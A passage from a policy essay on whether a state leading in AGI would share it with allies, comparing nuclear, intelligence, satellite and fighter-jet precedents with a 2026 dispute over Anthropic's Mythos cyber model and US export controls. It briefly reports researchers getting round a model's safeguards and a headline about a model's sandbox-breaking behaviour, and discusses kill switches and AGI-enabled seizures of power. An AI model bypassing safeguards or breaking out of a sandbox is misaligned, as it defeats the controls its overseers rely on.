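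Britain's lost veto may have been worth less than it seems, because Britain held no key or component that the Americans needed to use a bomb. It could only have objected, and an American president at war might have gone ahead anyway. Splitting an AGI's encrypted weights among the partners would give them a stronger veto.

### Britain's own bombs

A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb. The wartime work helped a great deal, because scientists who had been at Los Alamos returned with expertise that Congress could not take back, although their knowledge had gaps, such as how to work plutonium metal. Talks about closer cooperation with the Americans ended in early 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had also worked at Los Alamos, for spying for the Soviet Union.

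Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. British leaders hoped this would persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons technology again, but a month later the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, leaving Britain behind again. In 1954 the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. The first tests, in May and June 1957, gave smaller explosions than the designers wanted, but a test on 8 November 1957 succeeded.

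In July 1958 Congress amended the law, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". The agreement is still in force. Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada between 1962 and 1991, and shared data from them with the United States.

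The wording of the 1958 amendment suggests that Britain's own programme mattered. The amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain was the only ally that had.

The timing complicates this explanation. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the shock made the US government keener to pool effort with its allies. Later that month, President Eisenhower promised Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. The successful British test came after this promise, so it can't have caused it, though it may have helped in Congress. The Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs by then, so keeping the secret from Britain protected much less than it had in 1946.

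France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but got no agreement like Britain's, although the United States gave it limited, secret help from the 1970s. An ally with its own weapons programme evidently still needed the lead state to trust it and want what it could offer.

### What each asset bought

Britain had three things to trade at different times, and they brought different returns.

In return for its wartime contribution, Britain gained entry to the Manhattan Project, an education for its scientists, and a set of promises from the United States. Its scientists kept what they had learned, but the United States stopped honoring the promises within about a year of the war's end, once Britain had nothing more to give that the Americans urgently needed. This fits the earlier argument that a leading state deciding whether to keep sharing has no reason to consider what its partners have already contributed.

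Britain's control of ore led the Americans to resume negotiations and got Britain a limited exchange of information, which excluded weapon designs. Britain could have held out for more, but only by slowing production of the American bombs on which its own defence depended. Its leverage was also temporary. Lovett wanted to secure supplies until new techniques made America less dependent on imports.

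Britain's own weapons were probably the main reason for the full exchange of 1958. By then Britain could offer designs and test results that American scientists found useful. The United States also had less to lose by sharing, since Britain could already build the weapons the Americans would describe. In the notation used earlier, *c*, the partner's contribution, had risen, and *e*, the value of the lost edge, had fallen.

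The United States and Britain shared more nuclear weapons technology in 1958 than in 1946, even though the military stakes had not fallen. The largest British test of 1958 yielded about three megatons, roughly 200 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union could by then strike back. More dangerous weapons therefore do not always lead allies to share less.

An ally might decide to keep its own AI programme even if it joins an American project. That would strengthen its position if the project broke down, but would duplicate some of the cost a joint project is meant to save. Starting a programme after a break might be too late. Britain took more than six years after the McMahon Act to build its first bomb, and another five to build a working hydrogen bomb. If an AGI lead compounds over months, an excluded partner may not have that long to catch up.

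### The codebreaking agreement

In March 1946, almost five months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, the United States and Britain agreed to share signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting and decoding other states' communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined the agreement, now known as UKUSA, and the five countries are called the Five Eyes. The arrangement has lasted eighty years.

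The agreement covers some of the most sensitive work that governments do. Under its 1946 text, the two sides would exchange intercepted messages, decoded and translated texts, and captured code material. Either could make an exception only if the other agreed, and both undertook to keep exceptions to a minimum. They had more freedom to withhold their methods. Either side could withhold a technique if it had special reasons to and told the other that it was holding something back.

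The same two governments therefore stopped sharing atomic research and opened up their codebreaking to each other in the same year. Espionage does not explain the difference very well, since Soviet agents infiltrated both. One of those agents, Kim Philby, was Britain's intelligence liaison officer in Washington from 1949 to 1951, and the codebreaking exchange continued after he was exposed.

Intelligence sharing lasted partly because both sides kept contributing. Britain had listening stations across its empire, including in Cyprus and Hong Kong, that could pick up signals American stations could not. These stations produced new material every day, so if the United States had stopped sharing, it would have lost future intercepts as well as Britain's goodwill. In 1946, by contrast, it already had most of what British physicists could tell it about the bomb.

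No law conflicted with the signals intelligence agreement either, so the officials who signed it could keep running it. Congress did not vote on the agreement, and the two governments published its text only in 2010. Similar secrecy had hurt the Quebec Agreement on atomic weapons, because legislators who didn't know about it passed a law that contradicted it.

Sharing intelligence with an ally has different consequences from sharing a weapon design. A decoded Soviet message is as useful to Washington after London has read it, as long as Moscow doesn't find out. The message may have enormous military value, but it gives neither ally much advantage over the other, so the main danger in sharing it is a leak. Sharing a bomb design gives the ally a new power to act alone, and perhaps to drag its partner into a war.

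UKUSA suggests that something can be militarily important without having positional value, though the objection to sharing AGI tends to treat the two as the same. An AGI project might find it fairly easy to share a warning about a Chinese cyberattack or a fix for a flaw in software that all the partners use, but sharing the model that produced them would be closer to sharing the atomic bomb.

Intelligence sharing among allies has been conditional. After New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons, the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand from 1985, but did not expel it from the Five Eyes group. A lead state can punish a partner by sending it less while leaving the agreement in place.

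### Intelsat

Intelsat had some military importance, though much less than codebreaking. The Pentagon wanted satellites that could reach troops in remote places and might keep working after a nuclear attack, and the rockets that launched them could also carry warheads.

Under the interim rules of 1964, the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But for fourteen kinds of major decision, the United States needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so it could not pass these measures without the support of at least one European government.

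For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the missing votes, so the European members, voting together, could delay a decision for two months but not block it. Forethought notes that in practice members took most decisions unanimously. Members also received free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which is more than the space station's partners get from each other.

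The United States could have built the satellite system alone. Europe considered threatening to launch a rival but realised that it lacked the technology. In Forethought's study, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Washington nevertheless chose a joint system *because* satellites were strategically important. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and imposing its own system would have undermined both.

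Intelsat is a good argument against assuming that strategic value always discourages sharing. But its strategic value was mostly prestige and influence, which grew as more countries joined, whereas a weapon's value to its owner usually falls as more countries get it. Intelsat shows that a leader will share when the advantage comes from sharing, and it would be a closer precedent for AGI if Washington mainly wanted the world to adopt American AI.

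The member states also kept the most sensitive uses and technology out of Intelsat. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for classified traffic, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. The United States had a monopoly on launches, so partners bought launches on American rockets without learning how to make them. The space station's partners later protected sensitive technology in much the same way. This worked for satellites because separate machines could carry telephone and military traffic, but it may not be possible to separate an AGI's civilian and military uses like this.

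### The F-35

Belfield's preferred precedent, the F-35, is a weapon from the start. It is a stealth fighter, which radar has difficulty detecting. Its eight foreign partners joined at three levels according to what they paid towards development:

- Britain was the only partner at the first level, with about $2 billion.
- Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million for the second.
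- Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined at the third, for somewhere between $100 million and $200 million each.

A higher level brought more staff in the programme office and more influence over the design. It did not guarantee a share of the manufacturing work, because companies from partner countries had to compete for contracts on price and quality, as they did at Intelsat. Partners had seats on a steering board, but the Pentagon ran the programme and made the final decisions on technology.

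Helping to pay for the aircraft did not give partners full access to its software. Britain wanted enough access to maintain and modify its own jets without American help, and in 2006 its procurement minister threatened to pull out if it was refused. The two governments reached an understanding that Britain would have the independence it needed to operate the aircraft. But in 2009 an official in the programme office confirmed that no partner would get the source code, the human-readable instructions a programmer needs to change the software freely. Partners do contribute, in laboratories in the United States, to the data files that describe the radars and missiles the aircraft may encounter.

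A partner therefore owns the aircraft and can fly it, but depends on the United States for spare parts and software updates. An AGI project could similarly let partners run a sealed copy of the model that only the lead state could retrain. This would give them more than remote access would. They would still be vulnerable if the lead state stopped supplying updates, and a model without updates might become obsolete much faster than a fighter does.

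Turkey's contribution to the F-35 programme did not stop the United States from removing it in 2019. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts, including sections of the fuselage. But it had also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and the United States feared that Russia could learn how to detect the F-35 if Turkey operated the two together. Deliveries of the S-400 began on 12 July, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later. The aircraft already built for Turkey stayed in the United States.

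Turkey's place in the supply chain made its removal expensive but did not prevent it. Replacing the Turkish suppliers cost the Pentagon more than half a billion dollars, and some of them kept making parts for a few years until the Pentagon found replacements. Turkey called the decision unfair and contrary to the programme's agreements, while American officials had repeatedly warned it about the consequences. The episode is probably better evidence of what happens when a partner's loyalty is in doubt than of a leader seizing an advantage over a loyal ally. Even so, it was Washington that judged whether Turkey was still reliable enough.

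### Comparing the cases

The table treats the atomic case as three periods, since the terms changed so much. The rankings of military weight are rough judgements.

| Case | What partners contributed | Military weight | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1943–46 | Early research, scientists, nickel, help in buying ore | Very high | Mainly American; Britain had a veto on paper | Britain shared in the research; Congress cut it off |
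| Atomic bomb, 1948–57 | Uranium ore | Very high | American, with joint allocation of ore | Information in nine areas, but no weapon designs |
| Nuclear weapons from 1958 | Designs and test data from Britain's own programme | Very high | Each country makes its own warheads | A broad exchange that still continues |
| UKUSA, from 1946 | Intercepts, codebreakers, listening stations | High | Each country runs its own service | Near-complete exchange of results, less of methods |
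| F-35 | Development money, parts, orders | High | American | Partners get aircraft without source code; Turkey expelled |
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Capital, ground stations, custom | Moderate | American majority, with allied votes needed for major decisions | Shared technical data; the United States later gave up control |

Allies did not always share less of a technology when it mattered more militarily. Britain got more from UKUSA than from the F-35, and its access to nuclear secrets ranged from almost nothing to more than any other ally has had. Joint control declined more consistently as military importance rose. Partners had a real say over Intelsat's common system, where the military stakes were lowest. For weapons and intelligence, each country either ran its own programme or accepted American control. The one exception, Britain's veto over the bomb, had ended by 1948. This is discouraging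 for AGI proposals that depend on joint control, and somewhat less so for those that would only let allies use the model.

Four technologies are too few to separate the possible causes. The United States was the strongest partner in every case and Britain took part in all of them, so the pattern may reflect trust between those two countries more than the technology. The three atomic periods are also not independent, because each shaped the next. Finally, all of these projects got far enough to become well known, and a project that died because the leader refused to share at all would be less likely to appear in the table.

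None of the cases involved a lead that kept growing until partners had nothing left to offer. The American atomic monopoly came closest, but it ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb several years earlier than most American officials expected. Britain got its worst terms from the United States during that monopoly, but it was still a close ally under American protection and was free to build its own bomb. A state with a decisive lead in AGI might be able to prevent its allies from catching up, and the postwar record doesn't show whether it would do so.

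## Whether stronger allies give the lead state a reason to share

A lead state may want its allies to be strong even when it could keep them weak. Since 1949 the United States has spent heavily on defending countries that could not have held off the Soviet Union alone, mainly because it expected to be less safe if they fell. The first reply to the objection is that the same reasoning applies to AGI. If well-protected partners make the lead state safer, it has a selfish reason to keep sharing even after they have made their contributions.

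In the earlier notation, sharing pays when the partner's contribution, *c*, is worth more than the use the lead state gives up, *r*, plus the edge it loses, *e*. A security spillover, *s*, goes on the same side as the contribution:

*c* + *s* > *r* + *e*.

If *s* is large enough, the lead state should share even with a partner that contributes nothing. But *s* and *e* both depend on what it shares, and the things that add most to an ally's safety may not be the ones an AGI partner most wants.

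### The economics of alliances

The standard account of why large countries defend small ones comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), which treats an alliance's defence as a public good. This means that allies can't easily exclude one another from it, or can add a beneficiary at little or no cost. For example, once NATO was defending Germany and France against the Soviet Union, it could also defend Belgium at almost no extra cost.

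Their model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of defence costs 4. Big Atlantis values an extra unit at 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is the amount the two already have, and Little Atlantis values it at half as much. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 8 units and Little Atlantis 4. As allies, they both benefit from whatever either one buys. Big Atlantis still buys 8 units, but another unit is then worth only 2 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none. The larger ally pays for everything, and the alliance still has less than the roughly 9.3 units that would be best for the two together.

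Real alliances are less lopsided than this, but Olson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in 1964 figures for 14 of NATO's 15 members. Members with larger economies generally spent a larger share of their output on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory is encouraging for partners in one respect. They argue that a country is always worse off when another country that shares its interests falls to an enemy, because the enemy becomes stronger. A large ally therefore can't credibly threaten to abandon a small one, and the small one often has the better bargaining position.

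However, this explains why a lead state protects its allies, not why it would give them the means to protect themselves. In the example, Big Atlantis does all the buying, and it could also make all the decisions. The United States promised for decades to defend Japan with nuclear weapons without giving Japan any. It could likewise promise to defend Japan with AGI and keep the model in the United States.

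Todd Sandler and other economists later dropped the assumption that defence is a single good. In their *joint-products* model, the same spending produces some benefits that every ally shares, such as deterrence, and others that go only to the country that pays. A third kind is partly rival, because troops who guard a longer border guard each mile less well. Olson and Zeckhauser had already mentioned Portugal, which added to NATO's total when it raised troops to fight an independence movement in Angola. Portugal was one of the poorest members, but only the United States spent a larger share of its output on defence. When countries can keep more of the benefits for themselves, they pay more of the cost and leave less to the largest ally.

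An AGI would have joint products too. A list of flaws in a widely used program would protect every ally that runs the program. With computing time, one state's use leaves less for the others, and a new weapon design is worth more to a state when others lack it. The spillover comes mostly from products like the list of flaws. It gives the lead state a reason to share some of what an AGI produces, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest.

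The political scientist Joanne Gowa made a related argument about trade in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both countries richer, and either can spend the extra income on military power. That added power helps the other country if the two are allies and threatens it if they are enemies. Gowa and Edward Mansfield had found in 1993 that major powers traded more with their allies during most of the twentieth century, especially when the world was divided into two blocs. Gowa's explanation is that allies are less likely to change sides when there is only one other side to join, so a government can be more confident that the country it enriches will stay friendly.

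This matters for AGI because a lead state would have to guess how long its partners would remain partners. Suppose a stronger partner is worth *s* to the lead state while it stays loyal, costs it *h* if it turns hostile, and will stay loyal with probability *q*. Strengthening the partner pays when

*qs* > (1 − *q*)*h*.

If *h* is three times *s*, the lead state needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the partner won't turn against it, and if *h* is nine times *s*, more than 90 percent sure. But if the lead state can take back what it gave as soon as the partner turns against it, *h* is close to zero and helping is worthwhile even when the partner is unreliable. The lead state can do this if it shares access to a model on its own servers, but not if it hands over a copy of the weights.

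### Why the United States invited Russia

A spillover led the United States to share the space station with Russia, which was not an ally. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos, a Russian space trading company, for agreeing to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States said the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which exporting countries try to limit the spread of missiles. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology, though it still sold India some finished engines. In September Vice-President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to cooperate in space, and Russia promised to follow the missile rules. Russia received a formal invitation to join the station in December.

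NASA also agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years, much of it for the use of Mir, Russia's existing station. American officials hoped the work would keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home, since they might otherwise have gone to work for Iran or North Korea. NASA itself wanted Russia to join because it expected Russian hardware and experience to save time and money. Both *c* and *s* were therefore positive, and nobody has separated their effects.

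The security benefit was real but incomplete. Russia joined the missile regime in 1995, but some Russian organisations still helped Iran with missiles in the following years. In response, Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station in 2000. Five years later, Congress had to relax the restriction so that NASA could buy seats on Russian spacecraft.

The United States gave Russia money, contracts and a place on the International Space Station to keep people with dangerous skills working in Russia. None of this would have helped Russia much in a war. An AGI project could similarly hire foreign researchers who might otherwise work for a rival, without giving their governments the model.

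### Why an ally's software matters

AI could produce a more direct spillover through software. Allies run the same operating systems, send payments through the same networks and buy parts from the same suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one country's systems can often exploit it in another country, or use the first country's systems to break into the second's.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how this can happen. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread beyond Ukraine and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A weakness in Ukrainian software had harmed American companies.

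The lead state can't protect itself from break-ins by securing only its own organisation. Suppose a break-in at any of ten organisations would harm it, and nine of the ten belong to partners. If each has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a break-in for a year, and the chances are independent, there is about a 60 percent chance that all ten will. Making the lead state's own organisation almost invulnerable raises this only to 63 percent, while raising all ten organisations to 99 percent brings it to 90 percent.

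An AI that finds software flaws could help allies secure their systems, but the lead state can't simply do this for them, as it can with nuclear deterrence. Somebody in the allied country has to check the flaw, write the repair and install it without breaking anything. If an allied bank or ministry wrote its own software, the lead state would also need to see the code, which the ally may not want to show.

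In the illustrative model of the lead state's choice, such spillovers would add to *B*, the yearly value of cooperation. Suppose they raise it from 2 to 3. Future cooperation is then worth 27 instead of 18, and the lead state keeps sharing as long as

27 ≥ 5 + 200*p*,

where *p* is the chance that withholding brings a decisive advantage. The break-even probability rises from 6.5 to 11 percent. This is a useful gain but a fragile one. If the value of a decisive advantage doubled to 400 at the same time, the threshold would fall to 5.5 percent, below where it started.

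### Project Glasswing

A dispute in 2026 tested how much weight the American government gives to its allies' security. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Only the American and British governments had access, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

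The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank soon demanded access. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily, but no European institution could see the findings.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

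The new group reportedly included organisations in Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, which relays a Financial Times report, also lists the payments network SWIFT and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. Anthropic chose partners by how much harm would spread if someone attacked them, rather than by what they contributed.

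### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, the American government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose.

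The Commerce Department's order made no exception for allies, not even for other Five Eyes members. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) describes the order as requiring American approval before any foreign national used the models. The government could therefore, in principle, have approved an ally the next day.

The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Dragos and Cisco kept access to it but ENISA had lost access. ENISA may never have had working access, since a later Bloomberg report describes it as still negotiating terms with Anthropic over the summer.

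American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release it to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), a group of more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

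Accounts of what followed seem to conflict. On 1 July Anthropic announced that access to both models was "now restored". The next day, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the world's most powerful models. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after the controls ended.

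According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the export ban ended for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned for users everywhere, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued to "coordinate with the government" on access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Allies therefore no longer faced an export ban on Mythos 5, but they still couldn't get the model without an agreement in which the US government had a say. Axios reported that the Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again.

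### Access from July to December

Allies' access widened slowly after that. In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's defensive abilities through other companies' security products and expanded a programme that vets organisations before they can use the model, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 existed by then, but ENISA did not get it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original, did not get it either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It isn't clear whether Anthropic or the American government made that decision.

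The British institute was back for the next version, testing the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations could apply for access through the vetting programme. On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) that vetted American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

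Some participants in the earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. As of early December, allies could again use Mythos in some form, but American agencies had a more secure route to the latest version.

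### How much the episode counts for

If security spillovers strongly influenced American policy, we would expect the government to have exempted close allies from the order, or at least to have restored their access as quickly as that of American organisations. It did neither. The American organisations waited two weeks for Mythos 5 and ENISA waited about three months, although both were protecting some of the same software. This counts against the first reply, but there are several reasons not to give it too much weight.

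The order apparently targeted a technical problem. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government worried about what foreign users might do with it. Anthropic replied that weaker models, some already public, could find the same flaws. Its account gives no sign that officials wanted allies to have worse defences.

Personal friction may also have contributed. Administration officials claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). That friction can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Part of ENISA's delay also came from its own negotiations with Anthropic, which had begun before the order.

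The government may not have considered the effect on allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while it cut off close allies, many of which were already using Mythos to find flaws. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry 2026) points out that the order also undermined the administration's effort to persuade other countries to buy American AI. A spillover can influence the lead state's choice only if the state notices it. The model of that choice assumes that the state weighs advantages and disadvantages correctly, which the American government probably didn't do that Friday.

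Opinion in Washington was also divided. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who works on AI regulation, said the government should not have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes allies (HeadTopics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). She argued that the United States relies on those relationships. Her party had just won a majority in Congress, so a later government might well treat allies differently.

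Mythos is far from giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, so if the United States hesitated to share it with its closest allies, it would probably hesitate more over an AGI. However, the formal ban lasted only 18 days, which suggests that a complete cut-off was too damaging to keep up. Lost sales and angry American customers could explain why the ban ended as easily as concern for allied security could.

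### Repairs, access, weights and votes

An AGI project could share several things that would make its partners safer. The lead state's benefit from having safer partners is a much better reason to share some of these things than others.

| What the lead state shares | Security it gets back | Edge it loses | Can it take this back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and repairs | High for software that both use | Very small, unless it wanted to exploit the flaw | No, but it rarely needs to |
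| Use of a model on its own servers | Higher, because partners can check their own code | Small to moderate | Yes |
| Model weights | Slightly more than with access | Large | No |
| Votes | Indirect | Freedom to decide alone | Only by breaking the agreement |

Warnings and repairs are the easiest things to justify sharing, much like the decoded messages that the Five Eyes share. One exception is a warning or repair for a flaw that the lead state's spies would like to use. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency had found and kept secret for years, until someone leaked its hacking tool. The agency had something to gain from secrecy, but American companies were among the attack's victims.

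Access to the model also helps partners protect software they wrote themselves. But it carries more risk, because someone who can search a program for flaws to repair can also search for flaws to attack. The lead state can reduce this risk by vetting users, monitoring their requests and revoking their access.

The lead state would also have little reason to break a promise to share only repairs and defensive access. Withholding them would give it almost no chance of a decisive advantage (*p* is close to zero), so even a modest yearly benefit from keeping the promise would outweigh the temptation to break it.

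The case for sharing weights is weaker. A partner with its own copy could keep defending itself if a war cut its links to American servers, which would be of some benefit to the lead state. But the lead state would have to weigh that benefit against the risks of theft and of the partner turning hostile. A partner can also be well protected without a vote on how the project uses its model. Olson and Zeckhauser allow that an ally might supply extra forces in return for influence over policy, but it would then receive that influence in exchange for its contribution, not because of the spillover.

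The first reply therefore supports something like Glasswing, in which partners get help that the lead state can withdraw. This is much weaker than Forethought's split weights and two-thirds votes, and a government that had put billions into a joint project would be getting little for its money. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should have a part in setting controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, only a week before Axios described their exclusion from the best models.

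A lead state could make access more dependable without giving up weights or votes. It could promise partners the same version its own agencies use, or a period of notice before it cut them off. The space station treaty requires a state to give a year's notice before leaving, while Anthropic's foreign users had no notice. The risk is that a partner that turned hostile could keep using the model during the notice period. A few months' notice might be tolerable for a tool that finds software flaws. But if each new model were far more powerful than the last, the lead state would probably want to keep the right to cut partners off the same day.

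## Whether fear of misuse by one state leads to sharing

The second reply to the objection starts from the point that if AGI could let one state dominate the others, each state has a strong reason to stop any other from controlling it alone. The lead state may be tempted to withhold AGI because the stakes are so high, but other states might be willing to pay a great deal or make serious threats to get a share of control for the same reason. Some people inside the lead state might also want foreign partners involved.

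Rivals, such as China and Russia, would fear an attack. Partners, such as Canada and Japan, would fear that their ally could dictate terms to them. Citizens of the lead state would fear that a president, a general or a company's chief executive could use AGI to seize power at home. A joint project would not reassure these groups equally, and each could also respond in ways that don't involve sharing.

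### Rivals and the fear of attack

Belfield thinks a rival that couldn't win the race to advanced AI would have three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement with Washington, or threaten to escalate, with anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. He argues that including allies would make threats less likely, because a joint project is a better signal of peaceful intent. A rival might fear that one national leader would secretly decide on a surprise attack, but it would be less afraid if that leader first had to persuade several allied governments and companies.

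A joint project would also have to tell its own members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. The project could share some of this with a rival, along with redacted safety tests, without giving away any advantage. A national project could hide a training run more easily.

This argument about secrecy is fairly good, but a rival may fear an alliance's power as well as a surprise. An alliance has more money, chips and engineers than its leader has alone, and Belfield counts a clear lead over China among the project's benefits. The fact that NATO had many members did little to reassure the Soviet Union. Belfield accepts that rivals could feel threatened, and he proposes inspections and other checks to show them that the project is peaceful.

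The signal would also be weak under the voting arrangement he thinks most likely, in which the United States makes the decisions and consults its allies. An ally that learned of a planned attack could object or leave the project, but it could not stop the attack. A rival would have more reason to trust a project whose members could block the use of the AI.

### Partners and the fear of domination

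William MacAskill's plan for Forethought calls for a coalition of democracies to hold at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. Formally, no single country would control the superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that might follow. He thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because its members would fear one another and demand checks and balances. He also argues that since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random.

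The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The eight besides the United States would share 15 percent of the votes, or a little under 2 percent each on average. Major decisions need the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four of the eight could block one, even with only about 7.5 percent of the votes. Four could also refuse to unlock the encrypted model weights. But they could not make the project do anything against American wishes, because the United States would have 52 percent of the votes.

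MacAskill's draft treaty would also have the founders agree on limits to the model's goals, so that it was not loyal to any one country or person. But its list of major decisions omits starting a training run and deciding how much of the project's own research to hand over to AI, so the United States could apparently make both decisions alone. If AI research began to accelerate by itself, a model could become decisive before anyone asked permission to deploy it.

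The founders' kill switches might cover this gap. MacAskill included them in case the United States took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. But half the data centres would be in the United States, where American engineers might find a way to disconnect the switches.

The timing of the permanent agreement is another weakness. MacAskill's treaty is interim, like Intelsat's, and the members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Partners might then be negotiating the permanent terms when the lead state needed them least.

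MacAskill expects fear to help bring the United States into such a deal. Foreign researchers might refuse to help build AGI if it would leave America wholly dominant. Other governments could ban their citizens from working on American projects or close their markets to American AI. Some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. He admits many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close.

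He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happened. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it also limits what partners would gain, because terms that the United States would accept under weak pressure probably don't restrict it very much.

### Citizens and the fear of a seizure of power

A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and is sometimes stopped because enough of them refuse. AGI could remove that obstacle by doing their work. Someone in the lead state who worries about this might want foreign governments to hold part of the key to the AGI, because a president can't dismiss those governments.

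Belfield also argues that running the project with several democracies would make it harder for a small group to misuse the AI. The project would require public debate in each country, and the project's leaders would have to explain their plans to partners who could withdraw. The American government, by contrast, kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress and even from the vice-president, so very few people could question how it used the money or the bomb.

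Domestic institutions could provide some of the same protection without foreign partners. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project that the American government directly controls. It recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. It also proposes a protected way for staff to dissent and a separate division to plan for emergencies, including an attempted power grab inside the project. A president willing to defy Congress might also defy the board, but foreign partners could hardly rely on such a president to respect a treaty.

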